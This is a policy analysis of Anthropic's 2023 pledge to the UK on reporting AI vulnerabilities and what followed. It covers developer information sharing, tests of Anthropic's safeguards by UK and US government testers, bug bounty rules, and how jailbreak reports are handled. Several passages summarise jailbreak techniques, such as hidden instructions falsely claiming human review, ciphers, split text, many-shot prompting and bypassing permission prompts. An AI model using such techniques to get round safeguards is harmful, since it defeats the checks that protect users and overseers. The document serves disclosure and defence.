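# Anthropic's 2023 pledge to the UK on reporting AI vulnerabilities, and the bug bounties that followed

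## What the UK asked for and what Anthropic promised

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of language models. In October 2023, ahead of an international summit on AI safety, it gave the British government a written account of its safety policies in nine areas. One area was the reporting of vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that remain in an AI system after release. In a seven-sentence answer, Anthropic promised to work out how AI developers can warn one another about risks, and to share the lessons with governments. It did not mention bug bounties, the programmes through which companies pay outsiders for the flaws they find. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in Washington three months earlier, however, and it later ran bounties.

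### The request

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In September, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked the leading developers of "frontier AI" (general-purpose models at or beyond the level of the most advanced ones then available) to outline their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Anthropic sent its reply, *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, in a letter dated 5 October. The companies published their policies together on 27 October. The government's announcement listed six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Its page of links to the policies also includes Inflection.

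That page, a companion to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), also has the nine areas:

- responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance what safeguards a more powerful model will need
- model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker
- model reporting and information sharing
- security controls, including protection of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
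- a reporting structure for vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- prevention and monitoring of misuse
- data input controls and audits

Most of the terms used in the fifth area come from cybersecurity. A model vulnerability is a safety or security flaw in how a model or its safeguards behave, rather than in the ordinary software and servers around it. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give answers its developer has tried to block. Some jailbreaks produce only a single blocked answer, but a universal jailbreak gets past the safeguards consistently, across many forbidden questions.

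Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling the affected organisation about a flaw first and publishing only after an agreed delay. The delay gives the organisation time to fix the flaw, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to do so. Many organisations run a vulnerability disclosure programme for this purpose, with a published reporting channel and a set of rules but no payment. Some add a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. In a bug bounty, the company also pays outsiders for flaws they find and report under its rules, hoping that people who can break its systems will tell it first.

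### The government's yardstick

Alongside the companies' policies, the UK government published *Emerging processes*, a paper listing possible practices under the same nine headings. It describes them as a snapshot of promising ideas, not mandatory policy, and leaves each company to judge what suits its own models. The fifth heading covers a structure that lets outsiders identify safety and security issues, which the paper compares to the bug bounty programmes that organisations run for software.

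That heading covers three practices. A developer should have a vulnerability management process so that it can respond properly to reports. It should take in those reports through clear, user-friendly and publicly described processes, perhaps building on its existing channels for software flaws. It should also develop protocols for coordinated disclosure and for sharing information about flaws with others.

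For the management process, the government suggested eight classes of flaw that reports could cover:

- jailbreaking methods
- prompt injection attacks, in which a malicious actor slips instructions into what the model reads and so steers its behaviour
- privacy attacks, which extract sensitive training data or other users' conversations
- unaddressed misuse opportunities: harmful uses of a model's capabilities that the developer has not yet dealt with
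- controllability issues, or "misalignment", where a model acts in ways that diverge substantially from what its users intend or want
- poisoning attacks, in which an adversary has manipulated the training data to degrade the model
- bias and discrimination concerning protected characteristics
- performance issues, such as a healthcare chatbot that gives wrong information and harms patients

This covers more than a software security team usually would. Misalignment, bias and poor performance can occur without an attacker, and a nurse may be the person best placed to notice a bad medical answer.

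The government was more cautious about disclosure, since news of a flaw can alert attackers as well as defenders. It thought public reporting might not be justified if a flaw would take very long to fix or could not be fixed. It wanted developers to publish their rules for deciding who is told about what, to have ways to notify authorities, law enforcement and other affected organisations, and to share general lessons with the public, such as which incentives for reporters had worked. The government doubted that bug bounties would carry over easily from software to AI models. It also mentioned safe harbour for researchers, but under the separate heading of security controls.

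All this appeared 22 days after the date on Anthropic's letter. The government had engaged with companies while drafting, so Anthropic may have had a fair idea of what was coming. But its letter was not a point-by-point answer to these three practices, and it would be unfair to read silence on one of them as a refusal. The practices are still a useful yardstick because they show what people who had thought about the subject in 2023 expected a reporting structure to include.

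### Seven sentences

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* opens with the company's belief that, as language models become more capable, their developers need a "responsible disclosure process" through which they can "disclose to each other" any significant risks they discover, along with the corresponding mitigations. AI developers would therefore both send and receive the reports. The document cites coordinated vulnerability disclosure in cybersecurity as the precedent. That practice involves firms, governments and researchers, but Anthropic's version leaves out independent researchers.

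The process is supposed to make current and future models safer and to reduce misuse of the ones already in use. Once a developer has disclosed the evidence for a risk and its remedy, other developers and the firms that deploy models can check their own systems and apply the remedy. There is a decent argument for this, because a trick that works on one language model may well work on a competitor's, whereas a bug in one company's server code often affects only that company.

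Anthropic reported an action only in the fifth sentence of the text. After noting that the White House commitments had highlighted the importance of such a process, it added, "we are piloting this process with other AI labs." It did not name the labs, give a starting date or describe anything they had exchanged.

Anthropic then conceded that AI was at an early stage and that nobody knew what best practice in this field looked like. In the last sentence, it therefore wrote that it "is committing to experimenting with and identifying such processes" and to sharing what it learns with governments and other labs, as a contribution to best practice.

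The first half of that commitment is very hard to break. One trial with one other lab would count as an experiment, and a short memo about it could count as identifying a process. The second half is more definite, because the recipients either received something or didn't. But the recipients are governments and labs, so Anthropic could keep its word in private and nobody outside would be able to tell. In its paper, however, the government wanted lessons shared with the public.

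Some of the vagueness is defensible. A company that promised a detailed scheme in October 2023 would have been guessing at what worked, and Anthropic was open about not knowing. Still, Anthropic could easily have set a date for reporting on the pilot. The text has no dates, no measure of success, no form or address for outsiders to report flaws, and no mention of bounties. It covers only part of one of the government's three practices, the one on disclosure and information sharing.

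The "responsible disclosure process" in Anthropic's 2023 text was for AI developers to report to one another. It is easy to confuse with Anthropic's current Responsible Disclosure Policy, which is public and includes a form for outsiders to report security flaws to the company. Anthropic describes that policy on its Transparency Hub, the part of its website that covers its voluntary commitments. The 2023 text also appeared under a heading that the government had explained using bug bounties, so a reader who knows the newer policy can easily see a promise to outsiders that Anthropic did not make.

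### Where the bounty promise is

The neighbouring sections of Anthropic's response don't promise a bug bounty either. *Red teaming and model evaluations*, the most likely place for one, describes work with outsiders whom Anthropic had chosen: the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous capabilities; a benchmarking project at Stanford University; and an unnamed contractor that looked at misuse relevant to national security. In *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, the company wrote that it alerts authorities or other labs when it sees sufficiently concerning violations on other platforms. This is a kind of disclosure between developers, but it concerns what users do rather than flaws in models. *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* offers special access to Claude by arrangement with selected researchers.

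Bounties are also absent from Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, *Model reporting and information sharing*, *Identifiers of AI-generated material* and *Security controls including securing model weights*, the last of which mostly refers readers to a blog post. The remaining section is about data, which has little to do with paying people to find flaws.

The promise is in the document that Anthropic cited in its fifth sentence, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It lists eight voluntary commitments that several AI companies made in July 2023. The fourth is to "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", on the premise that weaknesses may remain even after robust red teaming. Companies commit either to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" that encourage people to responsibly disclose weaknesses, including unsafe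 model behaviour, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes.

The White House commitment is firmer than anything in the UK letter because it requires a bounty, contest or prize, which a company either has or does not have. But it sets no deadline, and a single contest would seem to satisfy it. It also covers only systems "within scope", which the White House text defines as generative models more powerful overall than those already released, a group that includes Claude 2. Claude 2 was still Anthropic's most recent model when it wrote to the UK government, so at that point Anthropic had promised a bounty only for some future, stronger model, not for the one its customers were using.

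Anthropic's citation of the White House list probably does not refer to this fourth commitment. In the letter, Anthropic described developers telling each other about risks. That matches the second commitment, under which companies work towards sharing information among themselves and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards. Anthropic called this "responsible disclosure", a phrase that occurs in the fourth commitment, where it means reports from third parties. The government's fifth heading corresponds to the fourth commitment, since six of the government's nine areas came from what companies had agreed to in July. The heading was therefore about reports from outsiders, but Anthropic responded with a plan for developers to share information with each other.

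### How reviewers scored it

Soon after publication, a group of 15 researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, compared the companies' policies with the government's paper. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published their review, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They split the government's paper into 42 practices and gave each company two points for each practice it met, one for each it maybe met and none for each it failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score.

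Anthropic came first with 82%. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each had 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. The reviewers attributed Anthropic's lead mainly to capability scaling, where it was the only company that had already published a policy. It lost points mainly on data input controls, because it seemed to have mistaken a question about training data for one about user data. The reviewers also wanted it to share more with external auditors and government authorities, an area where all six companies were weak.

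Anthropic's high score is almost worthless as evidence about its vulnerability reporting. The three practices under that heading carry six of the 84 points. Anthropic scored 82%, losing about 15 points, so it could have scored zero on all three and still finished first with the same total. The reviewers' discussion of Anthropic does not mention its vulnerability section. On a plain reading, that section earns nothing for a management process or a public reporting channel, and one point, perhaps two, for disclosure. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues were also marking how well the companies' documents matched the government's, so a company could score well on a practice by describing it, whether or not it carried the practice out. They called their work a rapid review and invited others to improve on it.

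### A commitment missing from the list

Anthropic keeps a public record of its voluntary commitments in its Transparency Hub. The version dated 28 August 2025 lists eight: the White House commitments of July 2023, two from the AI summit in Seoul, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and pledges on elections, child safety, image-based sexual abuse and extremist content. The list does not include Anthropic's response to the UK, even though Anthropic had used the word "committing" in it.

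The same page explains how outsiders can report problems, including through bounties on HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for its clients. Anthropic lists the G7 code beside this explanation as the commitment. By the update of 23 July 2026, Anthropic had added the Trusted Tech Alliance, but it still did not link its reporting channels, or its work on sharing information about risks, to what it had told the British government. Anthropic therefore publishes no progress report under the 2023 pledge, and readers have to judge from its actions whether it kept the pledge.

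## Disclosure between AI developers and to governments

In 2023, Anthropic proposed a process in which a developer that discovered a risk would warn its rivals in confidence and publish its findings last, if at all. This is harder than disclosing a flaw in ordinary software because the developer may have to warn many companies instead of one, and any of them could leak the information.

A flaw may also have no patch. A developer can retrain its model or add filters, but that often makes an attack rarer without ending it, and the filters also block some legitimate users. If nobody can say when the flaw will be fixed, there is no obvious date for publishing it.

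A company that reports a flaw to other AI developers gives its competitors a sales argument, and one that reports a dangerous capability reveals how strong its models are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that companies share less when they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or the loss of a competitive edge. Antitrust law also limits what rivals may arrange among themselves.

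### What became of the pilot

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) mentioned the pilot disclosure process ten weeks before the company wrote to the UK government. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing whether Anthropic's model could give harmful biological information, including on how to design and acquire weapons. Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish, but it wanted other developers to know about the risk and two remedies, changes to training and filters on the model. It was therefore briefing governments and labs, and piloting the process for disclosing such findings. So the pilot probably began with biological risks rather than jailbreaks in general.

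Anthropic does not seem to have published any later account of the pilot, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer changed a model as a result.

The pilot has a likely successor. On 25 October 2023, two days before the UK published the companies' policies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced that they were developing a "responsible disclosure process" for vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and their remedies. They said that some of them already had findings about national security to use as a case study. The announcement appeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) and in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The phrase and the subject matter both match Anthropic's pilot, though neither Anthropic nor the Forum appears to have said that one grew out of the other.

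### A warning before publication

The clearest case of Anthropic doing what it had described came in April 2024, when it published a jailbreak that worked on its own models and those of other companies. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company briefed other AI developers before releasing the full paper, shared the details in confidence with many researchers at universities and competing companies, and put some protections in place on its own systems.

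The flaw was still unfixed at that point. Retraining the model had only delayed the attack, and although one filter cut its success rate from 61% to 2% in one case, Anthropic was still working on others. In 2023 the UK government had suggested that developers might be right to keep quiet about a flaw they could not fix. Anthropic disclosed this one anyway, arguing that the attack was so simple that others would soon find it, that models were not yet capable enough for catastrophic misuse, and that having more researchers work on the problem would speed up a fix. These were reasonable arguments in 2024, but the second gets weaker with each new generation of models.

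Anthropic's account has some outside support. In 2025 the Forum said it had helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. But Anthropic did not say which developers it told, how much notice they got, or whether they fixed anything in time, details another company would need to copy the procedure.

### The Forum's agreement

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The lawyers and safety experts had needed about a year to settle its scope and legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

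- vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as the people trying to break into or manipulate a model, and their methods
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks

The members piloting the exchange are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. This restriction partly addresses the competition problem, since a company that learns about a rival's dangerous capability is not supposed to use that information to build a better product.

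In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. By May, the Forum was crediting the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms, but it gave no numbers or examples. Because the Forum is also an association of the companies concerned, its statements are only weak evidence that the sharing does much good, though they are good evidence that it takes place.

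The Forum also planned to pilot information sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May 2026 it was still exploring how to share information with governments, so the agreement did little to fulfill the part of Anthropic's pledge that concerned governments.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic looked mainly for signs of misalignment, while OpenAI's tests included jailbreaks. A developer that tests a rival's model can find flaws without waiting for the rival to disclose them.

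### Government testers

Anthropic has given more detail about its work with two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most of the reports in this work went from government to developer. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the government testers tried to get past Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Some of this testing took place before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

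The testers had far more access and information than an ordinary attacker. Anthropic gave them early versions of the filters, models with every level of protection from none to full, documents on how the safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses, and the scores the filters assigned to each attempt. A tester could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

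The testers found several kinds of weakness, and Anthropic responded to each in a different way:

- Hidden instructions could fool early filters, for example by claiming falsely that a person had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched this.
- One universal jailbreak disguised whole conversations so that the filters missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the entire class of attack.
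- Ciphers and substituted characters concealed harmful requests. Anthropic improved its detection of encoded text.
- Some universal jailbreaks split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic adjusted its filters to cover these blind spots.
- An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using this result to improve its safeguards when it published.

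The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and the access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Anthropic also advised other companies to give testers deep access, let them test repeatedly, and use specialists alongside public bounties. This advice is probably the best published example of Anthropic sharing what it had learned about finding flaws.

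A year later the British side of this arrangement was in doubt. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the latest in a line of models with exceptional hacking ability. Anthropic limits these models to approved organisations, which use them to find and fix software flaws under Project Glasswing. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing before release, although comparable American organisations had. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

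The British government did not criticise Anthropic. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" and that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic did not answer ITPro's request for comment and had given no public explanation when the reports appeared. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, neither side had said whether AISI would get the model later.

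In its 2023 pledge on vulnerabilities, Anthropic promised to share lessons, not models, so it did not break the pledge by withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The decision may have been an isolated one, since AISI had helped to test the safeguards on another new model, Fable 5, three months earlier. But Anthropic made the pledge to Britain, whose testers can't report flaws in a model they don't have. Their earlier work had been useful, including AISI's finding in April that an earlier version of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

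### June 2026

Three months before the Mythos 5.1 dispute, a report from one developer to another ended with the US government forcing two models offline. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Researchers at Amazon, a member of the Forum and one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round those safeguards.

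According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. This was the kind of disclosure Anthropic had proposed in 2023. But on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak with White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

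Other accounts make this look less accidental. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and at least five other companies called too. It was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) noted that an unnamed source had told Politico that the government asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would not discuss the details. None of these accounts describes Anthropic passing Amazon's finding to the government before Jassy did, though the model had been out for only two days.

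The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source familiar with the calls who said Anthropic had brushed off the government's concerns. A source close to the company denied this.

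According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

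Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, but Anthropic said that it had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws in later tests. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to what it described.

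On balance this evidence favours Anthropic, but it all comes through Anthropic, which ran the tests and gave Moussouris the report. Its first statement also omitted that, in one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic mentioned this only on 30 June, adding that every other model it tested could do the same.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls that day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. It also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to TNW's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

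The report had reached the right company within two days, but the models still went offline. Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no shared measure of how serious a jailbreak was and no agreed rule for when to report a finding to the government.

### Lessons shared in private and in public

Anthropic drew much the same conclusion and began work on a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft Anthropic published in July 2026 rates jailbreaks related to cyberattacks from 0 to 4. Assessors consider how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools would, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. They can raise the resulting level at their discretion but can't lower it.

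If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, it is rated 0 overall, with no further scoring. Anthropic drafted this scale during a dispute over the Amazon finding, which, on Anthropic's account, would probably have been rated 0. The rule is still sensible, since blocking one model achieves little if attackers can use another. But it also means that a jailbreak's rating falls whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

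Anthropic also promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant jailbreaks, and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response. This is much more specific than its 2023 pledge, but it is part of a plan for working with the US government, and Anthropic did not offer the same to Britain.

Anthropic has shared a fair amount privately. It warned competitors in 2024, joined the Forum's agreement, and gave British and American testers a record of its known weaknesses. The Forum and AISI each confirm part of this. Read literally, the 2023 promise requires no more than that, although outsiders can't judge how useful the recipients found the information.

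The public has received less information. Anthropic has published useful lessons about working with government testers and a draft method for rating jailbreaks, but very little about the process it set out to pilot, such as how much notice competitors need before publication and whether they act on a warning. The Forum's May 2026 paper comes closest, with sensible general advice but no worked cases.

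## Channels through which outsiders can report flaws

Anthropic's exchanges with rivals and governments are open only to organisations it already deals with. A student or freelance security researcher who finds a flaw in Claude needs a public reporting channel, and a usable one has five parts:

- an address, meaning a form or inbox that somebody reads
- a scope, so that people know which flaws the company wants to hear about
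- a response time
- rules on when the finder may publish
- a safe harbour, because probing a company's systems can otherwise end in a lawsuit

Anthropic offers all five for flaws in its software. For jailbreaks and other model vulnerabilities, the only thing it clearly offers is an address, and it has listed two different addresses on its official pages.

### Two years of changing rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives only the date of its last update, 14 February 2025, so it is unclear when the company first published it. Anthropic was already using that name for rules it posted on HackerOne on 3 September 2024.

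Those rules belonged to an unpaid vulnerability disclosure programme. The earliest dated version still on the platform (Anthropic, 2026) is from 6 August 2024 and looks like a standard template. It covered every digital asset that Anthropic owned or ran and did not mention AI models. Researchers could not discuss a flaw outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company had fixed it.

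Four weeks later Anthropic replaced the template with its own text. The new text covered technical flaws in the company's websites, applications and other internet-facing systems, and excluded adversarial testing of models and problems with what models write. Researchers needed "prior written approval" before they told anyone else about a flaw, so Anthropic could in principle have kept a finding secret permanently by withholding approval.

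On 14 February 2025 Anthropic changed "written approval" to "written notice" and added a note that it fully supported researchers' right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. The new wording is better for researchers because Anthropic no longer decides whether they may publish. But they still have to wait for the notice, and Anthropic set no deadline for sending it, so it could delay publication indefinitely by not answering.

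In the same revision, Anthropic encouraged anyone who found a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each company separately, and promised never to restrict such reports. This serves the purpose of the 2023 pledge, except that the outsider, rather than Anthropic, warns the other developers. However, the policy excluded jailbreaks, which are probably the flaws most likely to affect several services.

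Two later changes favoured Anthropic. From October 2025, anyone who submitted a report gave the company full rights to use it to address the flaw, including by sharing details with third parties. From February 2026, researchers had to supply a working demonstration, and Anthropic could close theoretical reports written by AI. Both changes have sensible uses. Anthropic may need to tell a supplier about a flaw that the supplier can fix, and AI tools make it easy to send a security team many plausible reports of flaws that don't exist.

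On 7 May 2026 Anthropic stopped accepting new reports through the disclosure programme and directed researchers to a public bug bounty for its infrastructure and code. Anthropic had listed a private bounty for security vulnerabilities in November 2024, but the public one let researchers earn rewards without an invitation.

Under the new rules, Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report of a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause, so some researchers will get nothing for good work. A report that leads only to a warning in the documentation may earn $100. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is supposed to ask the user's permission before it runs certain commands. Anthropic is working on a general fix for ways to bypass these prompts. It still welcomes reports of bypasses but expects to close many as duplicates.

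### What Anthropic promises on software flaws

Researchers can report flaws through HackerOne or a direct submission form, both of which are easy to find. The scope is also fairly clear, though Anthropic's website policy excludes systems that other companies own or run, including much of the software around Claude.

The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Matthews (2026) writes in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the firm got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services but did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Under Anthropic's policy, reports of such flaws go to whoever makes the affected product. Many of the flaws were still unfixed in late November 2026.

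Anthropic promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days. It also promises to evaluate the report promptly and to fix a confirmed flaw "to the extent feasible", but sets no deadline for either. These commitments are normal for a security team, and the acknowledgement is the easiest for a researcher to check.

The bounty rules require researchers to wait for "written confirmation" from Anthropic before publishing. As before, the company supports their right to publish but sets no date after which they can do so without an answer, although it refers them to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines.

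Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of 90 days for both (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith and so qualifies for the safe harbour. Anyone who demands payment or makes threats loses it. The safe harbour covers only Anthropic's own actions. The August 2024 template went further by treating research within the rules as authorised and committing Anthropic to make that known if somebody else sued the researcher.

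HackerOne's records list a "gold standard" safe harbour for the disclosure programme from September 2024, so researchers in that programme may have had more protection than Anthropic's own text gave them. The same entry is blank for the public bounty, perhaps only because nobody filled it in, but researchers deciding whether to test a system would want to know if they were protected.

### Where a jailbreak goes

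Since September 2024, Anthropic has excluded jailbreaks from this process. It treats bypassing Claude Code's permission prompts as a software flaw, but getting Claude to explain something it should refuse to as a model flaw, which the bounty does not cover. Under this distinction, most of the eight classes of flaw that the UK government listed in 2023 are model flaws.

There are practical reasons for the split. A security engineer can usually reproduce a broken login page and patch it. A jailbreak may work only some of the time, and fixing it falls to the people who train models and filters. Jailbreaks are also common, and many are trivial, so a promise to answer every report within three days could take a lot of staff time to keep. Still, Anthropic could have made separate, more modest promises for jailbreak reports. Instead it gave an email address and asked for enough detail to reproduce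 the problem.

The address depends on which official page a person reads:

| Official page | Date of version | Inbox for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne disclosure programme | 3 September 2024 | usersafety@ |
| HackerOne disclosure programme | 25 October 2024 | modelbugbounty@ |
| Transparency Hub | 19 November 2024 | usersafety@ |
| HackerOne disclosure programme | 14 February 2025 | modelbugbounty@ |
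| Responsible Disclosure Policy on the website | 14 February 2025 | usersafety@ |
| HackerOne public bounty | 7 May 2026 | modelbugbounty@ |
| Transparency Hub | 23 July 2026 | usersafety@ |

On 14 February 2025 Anthropic updated its website and its HackerOne page with nearly identical text, but the two gave different email addresses for reports. This looks like an oversight rather than a policy, though it has lasted a long time. The website still gave the usersafety@ address in July 2026, almost two years after Anthropic had switched to the other address on HackerOne.

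In August 2026, a researcher who wants to report a working jailbreak will find one address, usersafety@, on Anthropic's website and another, modelbugbounty@, on HackerOne. Both inboxes may reach the same team, but she has no way of knowing that, so the cautious choice is to write to both.

Anthropic has not given a response time specifically for jailbreak reports. It promises to respond within three days in policies that exclude jailbreaks, but those policies also invite people to report jailbreaks by email. Someone who sends such an email could therefore argue that it is a submission covered by the promise.

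Someone who reports a jailbreak should not expect money either, despite the name of the second inbox. The public bounty excludes jailbreaks, which Anthropic pays for through separate, invitation-only bounties.

Her legal position is the hardest thing to work out. On a generous reading, Anthropic asked for jailbreak reports in the same document that contains the safe harbour, so someone who finds a jailbreak carefully and reports it privately is following the policy. On a strict reading, the safe harbour protects only research into vulnerabilities the policy covers, and the website version explicitly excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". HackerOne's records also have a field for an AI-specific safe harbour, which is blank for Anthropic's bounty.

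The generous reading seems more natural, and suing someone for accepting its invitation would make Anthropic look very bad. But a safe harbour is meant to spare researchers that guesswork. The promise also covers only legal action, so Anthropic could presumably still close her account. Before she starts, she can write to a third address, which the website policy gives for questions about whether planned research fits the rules. Anthropic could resolve the question for everyone by adding one sentence that extends the safe harbour to good-faith work on jailbreaks.

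### Whether anybody answers

In February 2024 a reviewer writing in a personal capacity checked how well sixteen companies were keeping their promises to the American and British governments on reporting flaws. The reviewer studied each company's process, submitted test reports to see whether it worked, and gave each company a score out of 20 that covered both software and model flaws.

Anthropic scored 13 and came seventh in this test of companies' reporting processes. Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA got full marks, Google DeepMind and Microsoft got 18, and OpenAI got 12. The reviewer noted that a company could have scored 17 just by listing a contact email and responding to queries. Anthropic had done much better in the autumn of 2023, when it came first in the review by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, which marked companies' documents.

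Across the sixteen companies, reporting worked much better for software flaws than for model flaws. The reviewer suggested two possible reasons: companies' security processes had been used more in practice, or companies took model flaws less seriously. The reviewer found every company's press contact within minutes, so difficulty in setting up a public contact was unlikely to be a cause.

Companies that handled both kinds of flaw through one process also scored better. With only sixteen companies, this may just mean that well-organised ones tend to merge the two, but it still counts against the separation that Anthropic has kept ever since. The score predates every version of the HackerOne rules.

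The more recent evidence comes from David Kuszmar, who researches ways around language models' safeguards. *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), published in July in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, described exploits that worked on nearly all the major models. The magazine later published his complaint about how Anthropic had handled his reports.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek account of that complaint, gives the main facts as he sees them. He had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, and the company marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, he tried one of them again and found that Claude was vulnerable to exactly the same prompts. He says that even a crude filter should have caught them, and that Anthropic did not answer his emails. Anthropic does not appear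 to have responded in public by 5 December, the date of the Greek report.

An official notice supports part of Kuszmar's account. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of flaws to the companies concerned and publishes notices about them. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits Kuszmar with finding the jailbreak he later retested, and lists Claude among the affected services. CERT/CC notified Anthropic on 6 March 2025 and had received no statement from the company when it published the notice seven weeks later.

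The only statement in CERT/CC's notice came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X had sent none. CERT/CC also wrote that various companies had altered their services to block the jailbreaks. It didn't name them, so Anthropic may have fixed the problem without telling the centre.

There are fairly innocent explanations for what Kuszmar found in November. Anthropic may have blocked the jailbreak on one model and reintroduced it in a later one. It may have judged the flaw too minor to pursue, and CERT/CC rated both jailbreaks as low in severity on their own. But if Anthropic had decided to leave the flaw unfixed, "resolved" was the wrong word, and a short email would have cleared up the confusion. All this assumes that Kuszmar has described his correspondence and test accurately.

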